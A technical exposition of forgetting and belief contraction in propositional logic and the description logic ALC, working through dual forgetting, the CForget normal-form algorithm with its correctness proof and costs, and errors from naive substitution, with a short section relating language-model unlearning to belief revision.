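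Recovery is less secure than the other four postulates. Rienstra, Schon and Staab, in *Concept Contraction in the Description Logic EL*, apply contraction to concepts in EL, a simple description logic that has ⊓, ∃ and ⊤ but no negation or disjunction. Suppose we contract ∃storedWith.(Toxic ⊓ Flammable), the concept of a sample stored with something both toxic and flammable, by ∃storedWith.Flammable. The only remainder is ∃storedWith.Toxic. Adding ∃storedWith.Flammable back gives a sample stored with something toxic and something flammable, but these may be two different things, so recovery fails. Rienstra and colleagues therefore replace recovery with weaker conditions. For contractions that select a single remainder, one condition is that adding back anything we lost must bring back the concept we wanted to remove, which ensures that we lost nothing needlessly.

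### Forgetting a sentence

Lin and Reiter's original paper also covered forgetting a single fact, such as Student(john). From "everyone is a student", ∀x Student(x), their operation gives "everyone other than John is a student". Delgrande's definition cannot do this. It would keep every consequence in which the expression Student(john) does not occur, including "someone who is identical to John is a student", which implies that John is a student. Delgrande concludes that forgetting in his sense does not apply to facts, and that Lin and Reiter's operation on facts is a form of contraction.

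In *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States*, Becker, Kern-Isberner and colleagues (2021) tested whether the general properties of forgetting symbols could also hold for forgetting sentences. They worked with *epistemic states*, which rank assignments by plausibility. A person in such a state believes whatever is true in all the most plausible assignments. Forgetting a symbol extends easily to this setting. We give each assignment to the remaining symbols the best rank of any full assignment that agrees with it, and the resulting beliefs are exactly those that Delgrande's definition gives.

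For sentences, they needed counterparts of two properties of sets of symbols:

- Forgetting a set of symbols and then a larger set that includes it gives the same result as forgetting the larger set alone. Becker and colleagues treat ψ as included in φ if φ implies ψ. So if φ implies ψ, forgetting ψ and then φ must give the same beliefs as forgetting φ.
- Forgetting two sets in turn gives the same result as forgetting their union. Becker and colleagues represent the union by "or", because someone who no longer believes φ ∨ ψ can believe neither φ nor ψ. So forgetting ψ and then φ must give the same beliefs as forgetting φ ∨ ψ.

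They also required success, so that nobody still believes a sentence after forgetting it, unless it is a logical truth.

These conditions leave only a trivial operator. Suppose φ implies ψ, and we forget ψ and then φ. The inclusion condition makes the result the same as forgetting φ. The union condition makes it the same as forgetting φ ∨ ψ, which is equivalent to ψ, and Becker and colleagues prove that forgetting equivalent sentences must give the same result. So forgetting φ and forgetting ψ give the same beliefs whenever φ implies ψ. The conjunction of any two sentences implies both of them, so forgetting either one gives the same beliefs as forgetting the conjunction. Forgetting any sentence therefore gives the same result, and by the success condition no belief survives except logical truths. If the laboratory tried to forget *a* → *b* in this way, it would lose all of T.

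The conflict comes from how the conditions represent sets of symbols. In the inclusion condition, a stronger sentence represents a larger set, but the union condition represents the union of two sets with "or", which produces a weaker sentence. A calculation that is not in the paper shows that "and" avoids the conflict. If forgetting φ means keeping exactly the sentences that follow from the old beliefs and also follow from ¬φ alone, the operator is not trivial and satisfies all of Becker and colleagues' postulates with "and" in place of "or". For T and *a* → *b*, it gives the same result as the contraction that selects all four remainders. Becker and colleagues rejected "and" because one can usually give up a conjunction by giving up only one part, but this operator gives up both.

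Their proof therefore rules out one natural translation of the properties, but a better set of postulates may exist. Becker and colleagues plan to investigate which properties to change. They agree with Delgrande that contraction differs from forgetting symbols, but think his definition describes only one kind of forgetting, *focusing*, in which a person sets aside aspects that are irrelevant to a question.

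### Unlearning as belief revision

Hase argues in *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets* that removing a fact from a language model looks more like contraction than like forgetting a symbol. In belief revision, a person gives up an old belief and adopts a new one, and unlearning is only the first step. AGM describes an ideal reasoner who believes every consequence of their beliefs. A language model is not such a reasoner, so Hase treats unlearning as belief revision for a reasoner of limited rationality, and thinks much about it remains unsolved.

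One of these problems is scope. Researchers usually test unlearning with a *forget set* of questions that the model should no longer answer and a *retain set* that it should still answer. Suppose a model should unlearn who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2020. Hase asks whether it should still answer questions about how many men have held the office, or who was deputy prime minister that year. He thinks unlearning should have some of these ripple effects, but that people will disagree about which ones. The same problem arises with the laboratory's fifteen contractions. A forget set that contains only *a* → *b* leaves open whether *a* → *h* or *h* → *b* should be removed too.

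Hase also describes the goal as lowering the model's confidence in a claim to an appropriate level. A language model is harder to assess than a logical theory because it can express uncertainty in more than one way. It might answer "yes" with 95% probability, or it might always answer that it is 95% sure. It is unclear whether unlearning should change the probability of the answer or the confidence stated in it.

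He raises an objection to his own view: unlearning may really be about preventing data leakage, withstanding attacks or filtering content. This objection is serious for hazardous knowledge. The knowledge tested by a benchmark such as WMDP is mostly true and well supported, so a rational person should have almost no uncertainty about it and has no reason to stop believing it. The developer wants it removed because of what others might do with it.

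The objection counts more against appropriate uncertainty as a goal than against contraction as a tool. The AGM postulates describe how to remove a given sentence with the least loss, and none of them requires that sentence to be false or doubtful. However, removing as little as possible can leave too much behind for secrecy. If the laboratory contracts by *a* → *b* and weakens only *h* → *b*, it still concludes that uncertified samples with agent A need a sealed cabinet, and a confidentiality policy would have to specify whether that is acceptable. By recovery, if someone tells the laboratory *a* → *b*, it also regains the full rule *h* → *b*. Forgetting *h* offers more protection here, because the laboratory does not regain *h* → *b* even if someone later tells it *a* → *h*.

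### Dual forgetting

*Dual forgetting* replaces the "or" in Boole's formula with "and":

dual(φ, *p*) = φ[*p*/⊤] ∧ φ[*p*/⊥].

For T, setting *h* to true gave *b*, and setting it to false gave ¬*a* ∧ *c*. Dual forgetting therefore gives ¬*a* ∧ *b* ∧ *c*, which means that the sample does not contain agent A, needs a sealed cabinet and has a certificate.

This sentence implies T. If *a* is false, *a* → *h* is true. If *b* is true, *h* → *b* is true. If *c* is true, *h* ∨ *c* is true. T in turn implies *b* ∨ (¬*a* ∧ *c*), the result of forgetting *h*. So T lies between the two:

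¬*a* ∧ *b* ∧ *c* implies T, and T implies *b* ∨ (¬*a* ∧ *c*).

This is because forgetting *h* adds four models to T's six, while dual forgetting keeps only the two models of T that remain models of T when we switch *h*'s truth value. In both of those models, *a* is false and *b* and *c* are true.

In general, if dual(φ, *p*) is true in an assignment, φ is true there whichever value *p* has, so dual(φ, *p*) implies φ. It is also the weakest sentence without *p* that implies φ. Suppose ψ does not contain *p* and implies φ. Wherever ψ is true, it stays true when we switch the value of *p*, so φ is true for both values. Then dual(φ, *p*) is also true there, so ψ implies dual(φ, *p*).

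Dual forgetting is easier to compute than forgetting when the theory is written as clauses. Doherty and Szałas treat each clause separately, replacing it with ⊤ if it contains both *p* and ¬*p*, and otherwise removing *p* or ¬*p* from it. For *h*, T's clauses ¬*a* ∨ *h*, ¬*h* ∨ *b* and *h* ∨ *c* become ¬*a*, *b* and *c*. Two offices that hold different parts of T can therefore do this before they pool their rules and still get the correct result, which is not true of forgetting.

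A *necessary condition* for a sentence is one that the sentence implies, and a *sufficient condition* is one that implies the sentence. Forgetting *h* in T gives the strongest necessary condition for T that we can state with *a*, *b* and *c*, and dual forgetting gives the weakest sufficient one. We can also find these conditions for a single statement, assuming T. The strongest necessary condition for *h* is then *b*, which we get by forgetting *h* in T ∧ *h*, so every hazardous sample needs a sealed cabinet. The weakest sufficient condition for *h* is *a* ∨ ¬*c*, which we get by dual forgetting of *h* in T → *h*, so any sample that contains agent A or lacks a certificate is hazardous.

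A designer who wants to answer questions from the reduced theory needs ordinary forgetting, because its result follows from the original theory. Dual forgetting suits a designer who must satisfy the original rules without knowing a symbol's value. Doherty and Szałas describe a production process with two rules: at medium temperature keep the pressure low or medium, and at high temperature keep it low. If the temperature sensor breaks, forgetting the two temperature symbols gives ⊤, which doesn't help the operator. Dual forgetting gives "keep the pressure low", which satisfies both rules at any temperature. Similarly, a clerk who cannot tell which samples are hazardous can always satisfy T's rules by accepting only certified samples without agent A and putting them all in sealed cabinets.

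However, the result of dual forgetting would be wrong as a set of beliefs, because T does not imply ¬*a*, *b* or *c*. Doherty and Szałas call dual forgetting more informative, but the extra information consists of requirements, and the original theory gives no reason to think they are met. Sometimes they cannot be met. If the laboratory adds *h* itself to T, dual forgetting of *h* gives a contradiction, because no condition on the other letters can guarantee *h*.

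Dual forgetting can also help someone find out a sensitive fact. In another example from Doherty and Szałas, Eve works in human resources and is not allowed to ask Joe whether he has an addiction. She believes that a person who often refuses to drive either dislikes driving or may be addicted. She uses dual forgetting to find the weakest sufficient condition for a possible addiction that does not mention addiction, which is that Joe often refuses to drive but likes driving. She can ask him about both, and if both are true, she can infer that he may be addicted.

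The names of these operations vary. Doherty and Szałas call ordinary forgetting "strong" and dual forgetting "weak", although dual forgetting gives the logically stronger result. *Techniques for Measuring the Inferential Strength of Forgetting Policies* (2024) uses the same names. Delgrande reports that Zhang and Zhou use "strong forgetting" for Lin and Reiter's definition in first-order logic, and "weak forgetting" for one based on which sentences the models satisfy. Their weak forgetting never adds information, unlike that of Doherty and Szałas. Zhang and Foo use the same two words for ways of rewriting rule programs.

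The table below shows what each operation does to T and how many of the sixteen assignments the result allows. For contraction, it shows the choice that weakens only *h* → *b*.

| Operation | Result | Assignments allowed | Relation to T | Implies *a* → *b*? | Implies *b* ∨ *c*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | T | 6 | the same | yes | yes |
| Deleting sentences with *h* | ⊤ | 16 | follows from T | no | no |
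| Contracting by *a* → *b* | (*a* → *h*) ∧ (*h* ∨ *c*) ∧ ((*h* ∧ ¬(*a* ∧ *c*)) → *b*) | 7 | follows from T | no | yes |
| Forgetting *h* | (*a* → *b*) ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*) | 10 | follows from T | yes | yes |
| Dual forgetting of *h* | ¬*a* ∧ *b* ∧ *c* | 2 | implies T | yes | yes |

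## Forgetting a concept inside a description: the normal form and the algorithm

The letter *h* in T has a single truth value, so Boole's formula needs only two cases. In a description logic, the concept Hazardous can be true of some things and false of others. A description such as ∃storedWith.Hazardous also concerns a sample's neighbours, not the sample. Substituting ⊤ and ⊥ directly into such a description can therefore give a wrong result. In ALC, we can avoid this by first rewriting the description in a suitable form.

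### The two conditions

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Uniform Interpolation for ALC Revisited*, define forgetting for a single description. Let X be a description and V a concept name or role name in it. A description X′ that uses only the other symbols of X is a result of forgetting V if it meets two conditions:

- (RF1) X ⊑ X′.
- (RF2) If Y also uses only the other symbols of X, and X ⊑ Y and Y ⊑ X′, then Y is equivalent to X′.

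By (RF1), everything that fits X also fits X′. By (RF2), no description without V lies strictly between the two, so X′ is the strongest description without V that subsumes X. To see why, suppose that Y does not contain V and that X ⊑ Y. Then X ⊑ X′ ⊓ Y ⊑ X′, so (RF2) makes X′ ⊓ Y equivalent to X′, and therefore X′ ⊑ Y. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Concept and Role Forgetting in ALC Ontologies*, state the second condition directly in this form and allow Y to contain any symbol except V. This is the definition we used for T, with ⊑ in place of "implies", and any two results are equivalent for the same reason as before.

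In an example from both papers, a research student is

Student ⊓ (Master ⊔ PhD) ⊓ ∃supervised.Professor,

a student at master's or doctoral level with at least one professor as a supervisor. If we use the description only for students, we can forget Student, which leaves (Master ⊔ PhD) ⊓ ∃supervised.Professor. If we instead forget Professor in the original description, we get Student ⊓ (Master ⊔ PhD) ⊓ ∃supervised.⊤. The student still has a supervisor, but the supervisor can be anyone. Forgetting both symbols, in either order, gives (Master ⊔ PhD) ⊓ ∃supervised.⊤.

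These results are easy to find because each forgotten symbol occurs only once. When a symbol occurs in two places, the two parts can together imply something that neither implies alone, as *a* → *h* and *h* → *b* do in T. Suppose a sample shares storage only with things that are hazardous or labelled, and with at least one thing that is not hazardous. Then it shares storage with something labelled. This conclusion does not contain the symbol Hazardous, so forgetting Hazardous must preserve it. The normal form makes such conclusions explicit before we remove the symbol.

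### Building the normal form

Wang and colleagues use the description

D = (A ⊔ ∃R.¬B) ⊓ ∀R.(B ⊔ C)

and forget B. To give the letters a meaning, let R be storedWith, and let A, B and C be Certified, Hazardous and Labelled. D then describes the samples that are certified or share storage with something non-hazardous, and that share storage only with things that are hazardous or labelled. We put a description into normal form as follows.

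1. Move each negation inward until it stands directly in front of a concept name. For example, ¬∃R.F becomes ∀R.¬F, and ¬∀R.F becomes ∃R.¬F. D already has this form.
2. Distribute ⊓ over ⊔ to get a disjunction of conjunctions. Each conjunct is now a concept name, a negated concept name, or a restriction ∃R.F or ∀R.F, where F may still be complex. D becomes [A ⊓ ∀R.(B ⊔ C)] ⊔ [∃R.¬B ⊓ ∀R.(B ⊔ C)].
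3. In each conjunction, merge the universal restrictions on the same role, so that ∀R.F ⊓ ∀R.G becomes ∀R.(F ⊓ G). If a role has existential restrictions but no universal one, add ∀R.⊤, which is true of everything. D needs no change here.
4. Push the universal restriction into each existential restriction on the same role, so that ∀R.U ⊓ ∃R.E becomes ∀R.U ⊓ ∃R.(U ⊓ E). In D, ∃R.¬B becomes ∃R.(¬B ⊓ (B ⊔ C)).
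5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 inside every restriction, at every depth. In D, ¬B ⊓ (B ⊔ C) becomes (¬B ⊓ B) ⊔ (¬B ⊓ C).
6. Discard contradictory disjuncts, starting with the innermost. In D, we discard ¬B ⊓ B, which leaves ∃R.(¬B ⊓ C).

The result is

D′ = [A ⊓ ∀R.(B ⊔ C)] ⊔ [∀R.(B ⊔ C) ⊓ ∃R.(¬B ⊓ C)].

Every step preserves equivalence, so D and D′ describe the same samples. In step 4, for example, ∃R.E requires at least one related thing to be in E, and ∀R.U requires every related thing to be in U, so the thing in E must also be in U. We can now see directly from D′ that the non-hazardous neighbour is labelled.

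Step 6 has to work from the inside out because a contradiction inside a restriction can make a whole conjunction contradictory. For example, ∃storedWith.Hazardous ⊓ ∀storedWith.¬Hazardous contains no concept name next to its own negation, but step 4 turns the existential restriction into ∃storedWith.(Hazardous ⊓ ¬Hazardous), which is ∃storedWith.⊥. Nothing can share storage with a member of the empty class, so the conjunction is equivalent to ⊥ and we discard it. The restriction ∀storedWith.⊥ describes a sample that shares storage with nothing, so it is not a contradiction. If we discard every disjunct, the normal form is ⊥.

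In a finished normal form, each disjunct contains some concept names and negated concept names, and one block for each role:

∀R.U ⊓ ∃R.E₁ ⊓ … ⊓ ∃R.Eₙ, where every Eᵢ ⊑ U.

U and the Eᵢ are themselves in normal form. A simpler form, which omits step 4, was already known, and Wang and colleagues call it the *basic* disjunctive normal form. It is not enough for forgetting, because its existential restrictions may omit conditions that the universal restrictions impose on the same individuals.

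### The algorithm

Wang and colleagues call their algorithm CForget. To forget V in X:

1. Put X into normal form. If this gives ⊤ or ⊥, return it.
2. Replace the conjuncts that depend directly on V with ⊤. If V is a concept name, these are V and ¬V. If V is a role name, they are the restrictions ∃V.F and ∀V.F, and the whole restriction goes, including F.
3. In every remaining restriction ∃R.F or ∀R.F, replace F with CForget(F, V).
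4. Replace any ∀R.(⊤ ⊔ G) with ⊤, and return the result.

Step 4 only simplifies the result, since ⊤ ⊔ G is true of everything and so is ∀R.⊤.

To forget B in D, we apply steps 2 to 4 to D′. Both copies of ∀R.(B ⊔ C) become ∀R.(⊤ ⊔ C), and hence ⊤. The existential restriction ∃R.(¬B ⊓ C) becomes ∃R.(⊤ ⊓ C), which is ∃R.C. The first disjunct is now A and the second is ∃R.C, so

forget(D, B) = A ⊔ ∃R.C.

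A sample that fits D is certified or shares storage with something labelled. D implies nothing more about the sample that we can state without mentioning hazards.

We can check this result without the algorithm. D ⊑ A ⊔ ∃R.C, because a sample in D that is not certified has a non-hazardous neighbour, which must be labelled. It remains to show that any description E without B that subsumes D also subsumes A ⊔ ∃R.C. If a sample in A ⊔ ∃R.C is certified, it fits D when we count everything as hazardous. If it has a labelled neighbour, it fits D when we count everything except that neighbour as hazardous. In both cases the sample then fits E, because E subsumes D. Changing what counts as hazardous does not affect E, so the sample fitted E before the change too.

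To forget the role R in D, we replace every restriction on R in D′ with ⊤. The first disjunct becomes A and the second becomes ⊤, so their disjunction is ⊤. If we know nothing about what a sample shares storage with, we can learn nothing about the sample from D, because any sample would fit D if it had suitable neighbours.

The algorithm also computes dual forgetting, although the paper does not use it for this. The weakest description without V that implies X is ¬forget(¬X, V), because Y ⊑ X exactly when ¬X ⊑ ¬Y. For D, the negation is (¬A ⊓ ∀R.B) ⊔ ∃R.(¬B ⊓ ¬C). Forgetting B in it gives ¬A ⊔ ∃R.¬C, and negating this gives A ⊓ ∀R.C. D therefore lies between two descriptions without B:

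A ⊓ ∀R.C ⊑ D ⊑ A ⊔ ∃R.C.

Even when we cannot tell what is hazardous, we can be sure that a sample fits D if it is certified and shares storage only with labelled things.

### Why the algorithm is correct

The algorithm treats each disjunct separately, which is correct because forgetting distributes over ⊔. Suppose X₁ ⊔ X₂ ⊑ Y and Y does not contain V. Then X₁ ⊑ Y and X₂ ⊑ Y, so the results of forgetting V in X₁ and in X₂ are both subsumed by Y, and so is their disjunction. That disjunction also subsumes X₁ ⊔ X₂, so it meets both conditions for being the result of forgetting V in X₁ ⊔ X₂.

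As in propositional logic, forgetting does not distribute over ⊓. For example, forgetting A in A ⊓ ¬A gives ⊥, but forgetting it in each conjunct separately gives ⊤. But in the normal form, we can treat the conjuncts of a disjunct separately, because the concept names describe the thing itself and the block for each role describes the things related to it by that role. We have also discarded any disjunct in which these requirements conflict.

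It remains to show that forgetting passes through the restrictions in a block P = ∀R.U ⊓ ∃R.E₁ ⊓ … ⊓ ∃R.Eₙ. Wang and colleagues prove that if P is not contradictory, R is not V, and every Eᵢ ⊑ U, then forgetting V in P gives

P′ = ∀R.U′ ⊓ ∃R.E₁′ ⊓ … ⊓ ∃R.Eₙ′,

where the prime marks the result of forgetting V. If R is V, the result is ⊤. The paper also states the special case forget(∃V.F, V) = ⊤ without the condition that the restriction is not contradictory. This fails for ∃V.⊥, whose result is ⊥, but the general lemma includes the condition.

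The first half of the proof, P ⊑ P′, follows from U ⊑ U′ and each Eᵢ ⊑ Eᵢ′. For the second half, Wang and colleagues use the *tableau* method, a standard way to test whether P ⊑ Y by attempting to construct a thing that is in P but not in Y. Existential restrictions add related things, universal restrictions add requirements on those things, and disjunctions split the attempt into alternatives. If every alternative leads to a clash, such as a thing that must be both A and ¬A, then P ⊑ Y.

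Suppose that P ⊑ Y and that Y does not contain V. We can write Y as a conjunction of disjunctions and treat each disjunction separately, so let Y be

∀R.G₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ∀R.Gₘ ⊔ ∃R.H ⊔ L,

where L contains no restriction on R at the outermost level. One existential restriction is enough, because ∃R.H₁ ⊔ ∃R.H₂ is equivalent to ∃R.(H₁ ⊔ H₂). To construct a thing *x* that is in P but not in Y, the tableau needs *x* itself to be outside L, and it needs two kinds of related things:

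- for each ∃R.Eᵢ, a thing that is in Eᵢ and in U but not in H
- for each ∀R.Gⱼ, a thing that is in U but in neither Gⱼ nor H

The attempt must fail, because P ⊑ Y. The tableau can use a separate thing for each requirement, and these things place no requirements on one another, so at least one of them must be impossible on its own. This leaves three cases:

- If *x* cannot be outside L, then L is true of everything, and so is Y.
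- If the thing for some ∃R.Eᵢ is impossible, then Eᵢ ⊑ H, because Eᵢ ⊑ U. Since H does not contain V, Eᵢ′ ⊑ H as well. Hence P′ ⊑ ∃R.Eᵢ′ ⊑ ∃R.H ⊑ Y.
- If the thing for some ∀R.Gⱼ is impossible, then U ⊑ Gⱼ ⊔ H, and so U′ ⊑ Gⱼ ⊔ H. If *x* is in P′, everything related to it by R is therefore in Gⱼ or H. Either at least one of these things is in H, or all of them are in Gⱼ, and in both situations *x* is in Y.

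In every case P′ ⊑ Y, so P′ is the strongest description without V that subsumes P. The second case depends on pushing U into the existential restrictions. Without that step, the clash would show only that Eᵢ ⊓ U ⊑ H, and forgetting V in Eᵢ alone would not be enough.

### An earlier algorithm, and what ALC cannot express

Wang and colleagues were not the first to compute forgetting in this way. ten Cate, Conradie and colleagues (2006), in *Definitorially Complete Description Logics*, had already given a similar algorithm for concept names, though not for roles. Their normal form replaces the two kinds of restriction with one. For a finite list of descriptions F₁, …, Fₙ, they write

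∇R.{F₁, …, Fₙ} for ∃R.F₁ ⊓ … ⊓ ∃R.Fₙ ⊓ ∀R.(F₁ ⊔ … ⊔ Fₙ).

Every description in the list fits some related thing, and every related thing fits some description in the list. Once a description has this form and we have removed contradictions, we can forget a concept name by deleting it and its negation wherever they occur.

This method gives the same result for D. The first disjunct again reduces to A. The second, ∃R.¬B ⊓ ∀R.(B ⊔ C), becomes ∇R.{¬B ⊓ C, B ⊔ C}. Deleting B gives ∇R.{C, ⊤}, which is equivalent to ∃R.C.

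Ten Cate and colleagues justify their algorithm using *bisimulation*. Two things are bisimilar with respect to a set of symbols if they belong to the same concepts in the set and if everything related to either one by a role in the set is bisimilar to something related to the other by the same role. As Jung and colleagues explain, bisimilar things fit exactly the same ALC descriptions in those symbols. A thing fits the result of forgetting V in X exactly when it is bisimilar, with respect to the other symbols, to something that fits X. This resembles Lin and Reiter's definition through models, except that the two structures do not have to contain the same things.

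The difference matters when a description forces related things to be distinct. In an example from ten Cate and colleagues, we can describe a mother of at least two children with an extra concept name Q:

Woman ⊓ ∃hasChild.Q ⊓ ∃hasChild.¬Q.

This description requires at least two children, because one is in Q and another is not. Forgetting Q with CForget gives Woman ⊓ ∃hasChild.⊤, a woman with at least one child (this calculation is in neither paper). The result does not require a second child because ALC cannot count. A mother of one child is bisimilar to a mother of two identical copies of that child, and we can put one copy in Q and leave the other out. ten Cate and colleagues also study ALCQ, which adds counting to ALC. ALCQ can express "a woman with at least two children" without Q, so forgetting Q would preserve that condition. The result of forgetting therefore depends on what the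 logic can express about the remaining symbols, as well as on the symbol we forget.

ten Cate and colleagues call the inductive step of their bisimulation argument straightforward and do not write it out. According to a footnote by Wang and colleagues, one of the earlier paper's authors told them by email that they did not yet have a complete proof. Nobody doubted that a result exists, since Albert Visser and Silvio Ghilardi had already proved this in the 1990s. The tableau proof showed that a particular algorithm finds it.

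### What the computation costs

CForget takes exponential time in the worst case, almost all of it spent converting the input to normal form. If the input is already in normal form, the rest takes time proportional to its length. *Concept and Role Forgetting in ALC Ontologies* adds that the result is also in normal form, so we can convert a description once and then forget further symbols without repeating the conversion.

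Distributing ⊓ over ⊔ can double the number of disjuncts again and again, as in propositional logic. Pushing universal restrictions into existential ones can also cause exponential growth, even without any disjunction. To see this in a small example of our own, let X₀ be the concept name B, and let

Xₙ₊₁ = ∃R.A ⊓ ∃R.¬A ⊓ ∀R.Xₙ.

Each description is longer than the one before by a fixed amount. In normal form, however, Xₙ₊₁ becomes ∀R.Xₙ ⊓ ∃R.(A ⊓ Xₙ) ⊓ ∃R.(¬A ⊓ Xₙ), which contains three copies of Xₙ. The normal form of X₁₀ therefore contains 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies of B. Forgetting A leaves three restrictions with the same content at each level, which we can shorten to ∃R.⊤ ⊓ ∀R.(…), with the next level inside the brackets. The result is about as short as the original description.

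ten Cate and colleagues prove that a description of length *n* has a normal form of length at most 2 to the power of a constant times *n* log *n*. The same bound applies to the result of forgetting. An earlier proof by Giovanna D'Agostino and Giacomo Lenzi had given only a *non-elementary* bound, one that no fixed number of nested exponentials can express. A single description in ALC therefore always has a finite result of at most exponential length, whereas a whole ontology may have no finite result, because its axioms apply to everything at any distance.

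Wang and colleagues implemented CForget in C++ as a component of FaCT++, a description logic reasoning program. The later paper *Tableau-based Forgetting in ALC Ontologies* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes two practical drawbacks of the normal form. Rewriting destroys the structure of the original, which makes the result hard for its author to recognise. The algorithm also cannot reuse existing reasoning programs, most of which are built around tableaux.

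Their first alternative computes the result from the tableau itself, by expanding a description into trees of related things, with extra branches that record what the universal restrictions require. It removes only the trees with a clash outside these extra branches, because a tree with a clash inside one may still be satisfiable. For example, ∀R.⊥ fits anything that has nothing related to it by R. The method then reads a description back from the remaining trees, using only the symbols to keep. For D, reading back with all the symbols gives D′, and leaving out B gives A ⊔ ∃R.C, the same result as CForget. This still loses the original structure, so they also propose a second method. It starts from a description that subsumes the original and doesn't contain the forgotten symbol, then adds conjuncts at the top and inside its restrictions until it can't be made any stronger.

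## Errors from substituting without a normal form

Two shortcuts avoid building the normal form, which can take exponential time. Boole's formula takes the disjunction of two versions of a description, one with ⊤ in place of the symbol and one with ⊥. *Literal removal*, which is CForget without its first step, replaces the symbol and its negation with ⊤ wherever they occur. Both shortcuts are correct for some inputs, but for others the forgotten fact still follows, unrelated knowledge disappears, or the result is false.

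### A forgotten fact that still follows

Suppose a laboratory believes that every sample is hazardous, ∀x P(x), and wants to forget that sample *a* is hazardous, P(a). Using Boole's formula, it replaces P(a) with ⊤ in one copy of the sentence and with ⊥ in another. But P(a) does not occur in ∀x P(x), so both copies are unchanged and P(a) still follows.

Lin and Reiter avoid this by first rewriting the sentence so that P(a) appears wherever the sentence depends on it. They replace every expression P(t) with

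(t = a ∧ P(a)) ∨ (t ≠ a ∧ P(t)).

This does not change the meaning. If t is *a*, then P(t) and P(a) have the same truth value, and if t is something else, the second half is just P(t). The sentence ∀x P(x) becomes

∀x [(x = a ∧ P(a)) ∨ (x ≠ a ∧ P(x))].

Now Boole's formula works:

- With P(a) true, we get ∀x [x = a ∨ (x ≠ a ∧ P(x))], which is equivalent to ∀x (x ≠ a → P(x)).
- With P(a) false, we get ∀x (x ≠ a ∧ P(x)). This is a contradiction, because it requires *a* to differ from itself.

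Joining the two with "or" leaves ∀x (x ≠ a → P(x)), which means that every sample other than *a* is hazardous. P(a) no longer follows from this. If a laboratory has two samples, *a* and *b*, and only *b* is hazardous, the new sentence is true but P(a) is false.

A sentence can also depend on P(a) without implying it. Direct substitution again removes nothing from ∃x P(x), "some sample is hazardous". With the preparation, the result is ⊤, as Eiter and Kern-Isberner calculate in their example of a student named John. The whole sentence has to be removed because, if it remained, anyone who tested all the other samples and found them harmless could conclude that *a* is hazardous.

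A similar leak can occur when an object has two names. Suppose the laboratory knows P(b) but does not know whether *b* is another label for *a*. By our own calculation, forgetting P(a) with Lin and Reiter's preparation leaves b ≠ a → P(b). Without the preparation, P(b) remains, and anyone who learns that both labels belong to the same sample can infer P(a). Eiter and Kern-Isberner's examples avoid the problem by assuming that John and Joe are different people.

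### Harmless knowledge that disappears

Literal removal is unreliable in a different way. The table shows four descriptions from which we want to forget A. The second and third come from Wang and colleagues.

| Description | After literal removal | Correct result | Step that prevents the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A ⊔ B) ⊓ (¬A ⊔ C) | ⊤ | B ⊔ C | distribute ⊓ over ⊔ |
| ∀R.A ⊓ ∀R.¬A | ⊤ | ∀R.⊥ | merge universal restrictions |
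| ∀R.(A ⊔ B) ⊓ ∃R.(¬A ⊔ B) | ∃R.⊤ | ∃R.B | push universal restrictions into existential ones |
| (A ⊓ ¬A) ⊔ B | ⊤ | B | discard contradictions |

In the first row, literal removal gives (⊤ ⊔ B) ⊓ (⊤ ⊔ C), which is true of everything. But a thing that is in neither B nor C cannot fit the original. If it is in A, the second bracket requires C, and if it is not, the first requires B. Distributing ⊓ over ⊔ gives

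(A ⊓ ¬A) ⊔ (A ⊓ C) ⊔ (B ⊓ ¬A) ⊔ (B ⊓ C).

We discard the first disjunct and remove A and ¬A from the others, which leaves C ⊔ B ⊔ (B ⊓ C), equivalent to B ⊔ C. We can also prepare the description by writing it as clauses. Replacing a literal with ⊤ makes its clause true, so literal removal deletes every clause that contains A or ¬A. This is safe if we first add the missing prime implicate, B ⊔ C, which remains because it doesn't contain A.

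The countermodel for the second row is a thing with one R-neighbour. It fits ⊤, but it cannot fit the original, because its neighbour would have to be both in A and outside it. Merging the restrictions into ∀R.(A ⊓ ¬A) exposes this contradiction before we remove the literals. The description then still rules out R-neighbours, a constraint that does not involve A.

For the third row, take a thing whose only neighbour is outside B. It fits ∃R.⊤ but not the original, because the universal restriction would require the neighbour to be in A and the existential one would require it to be outside A. Pushing the universal restriction into the existential one gives ∃R.((A ⊔ B) ⊓ (¬A ⊔ B)), which simplifies to ∃R.B.

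In the fourth row, A ⊓ ¬A adds nothing to the original description. Literal removal turns it into ⊤ ⊓ ⊤, and the description then admits things outside B. A single contradictory disjunct can thus make a description admit everything, however many other disjuncts it has. Ten Cate and colleagues therefore remove contradictions first, and *Forgetting in Multiagent Modal Logics* gives a similar condition for a normal form that Moss introduced, where replacing a symbol's literals with ⊤ gives the correct result if the formula is satisfiable.

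Two examples of our own show the same kind of loss with roles and with names. To forget a role R, CForget replaces each restriction on R with ⊤. Doing this directly in (A ⊔ ∃R.C) ⊓ (B ⊔ ∀R.¬C) gives ⊤. The correct result is A ⊔ B, because anything outside both A and B would need an R-neighbour in C while having no R-neighbours in C. Distributing first again prevents the error.

To forget a name, we replace it with "something". If a laboratory's theory contains Toxic(s) and Flammable(s), replacing s in each sentence separately gives "something is toxic" and "something is flammable", which loses the information that one thing is both. Delgrande's method, which Eiter and Kern-Isberner describe, keeps this information by first joining all the sentences that contain the name with "and", then replacing the name throughout, which gives ∃x (Toxic(x) ∧ Flammable(x)).

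### Falsehoods that enter the theory

Boole's formula gives the correct result in all four rows of the table. It fails when a description needs some things to be in A and others to be outside it. The simplest case is

∃R.A ⊓ ∃R.¬A,

which requires one neighbour in A and one outside it. Replacing A with ⊤ gives ∃R.⊤ ⊓ ∃R.⊥, and replacing it with ⊥ gives ∃R.⊥ ⊓ ∃R.⊤. Both are contradictions, since nothing can have a neighbour in the empty class, so Boole's formula returns ⊥. But a thing with two neighbours, one in A and one not, fits the original. The correct result is ∃R.⊤.

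The error comes from treating a concept as if it had a single truth value. For a proposition *p*, Doherty and Szałas use Boole's formula to define the quantifier ∃*p*, "for some truth value of *p*", and two cases are enough because there are only two truth values. To forget a predicate, we have to check whether *some set of things* would make the sentence true. If a thing has two neighbours, there are four ways to choose which of them are in A: both, neither, or either one alone. Boole's formula covers only "both" and "neither", but the description can be true only if exactly one neighbour is in A.

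This also explains why Boole's formula works for a single fact. P(a) is either true or false, so two cases are enough once the preparation has made P(a) explicit. A laboratory with a complete list of its *n* samples can therefore forget the whole predicate P by forgetting P(a₁), …, P(aₙ) in turn. This produces 2ⁿ cases before simplification, one for each possible set of hazardous samples.

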